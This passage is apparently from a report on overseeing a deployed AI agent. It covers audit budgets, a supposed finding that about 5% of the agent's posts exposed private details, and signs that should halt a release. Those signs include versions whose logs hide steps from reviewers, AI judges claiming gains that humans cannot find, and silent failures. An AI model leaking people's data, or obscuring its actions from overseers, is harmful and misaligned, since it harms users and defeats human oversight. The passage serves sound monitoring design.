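| Request for reports | 100 users | How much flagging rises when the operator asks | 5 | Only after checking the flags |
| Channel for people who aren't users | Always open | New kinds of harm | 20 | No |

This comes to about 590 hours a month, or four full-time staff. Averaged over all tasks, it is 21 seconds per task. An operator that can run only one of these checks should choose the random audit for measurement, because it covers every type of failure that reviewers can recognise.

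The most urgent finding would be that 15 of 300 posts exposed someone's private details, a problem no user had flagged. This implies a rate of about 5% across all posts, with a 95% range of 3% to 8%. The operator should switch off posting until the agent reliably checks for private details.

Before each release, the operator should try the new version on a random group of users, with limits it has set in advance. Any of these signs should stop the release until someone can explain it:

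- Flags fall, but audits of both versions find about the same failure rate.
- Silent failures make up a much larger share of the failures that reviewers find, even if the total is lower.
- Reviewers find a harm above its limit, or haven't checked enough tasks to rule that out. If the limit is 1% of posts, the new version needs about 300 audited posts with no harm.
- Reviewers recognise far fewer of the hidden known failures than last month, in which case a fall in the audited failure rate may not be real.
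- AI judges report an improvement that human reviewers can't find.
- The new version's logs leave out steps that reviewers need to see, or its messages leave out details that users would need to spot a mistake.
- Several outsiders independently report the same serious harm.

The 180-day follow-up always covers an older version, so it can't be used to approve a new one. The operator therefore has to release updates gradually and be able to withdraw them. Very frequent updates make even the ordinary audit hard to use. An operator that released a new version every five hours, as Cursor has done, would release about 146 versions a month, and 600 audits would cover about four tasks from each. The operator could compare one month with another, but it couldn't tell from the audits which version had introduced a problem.
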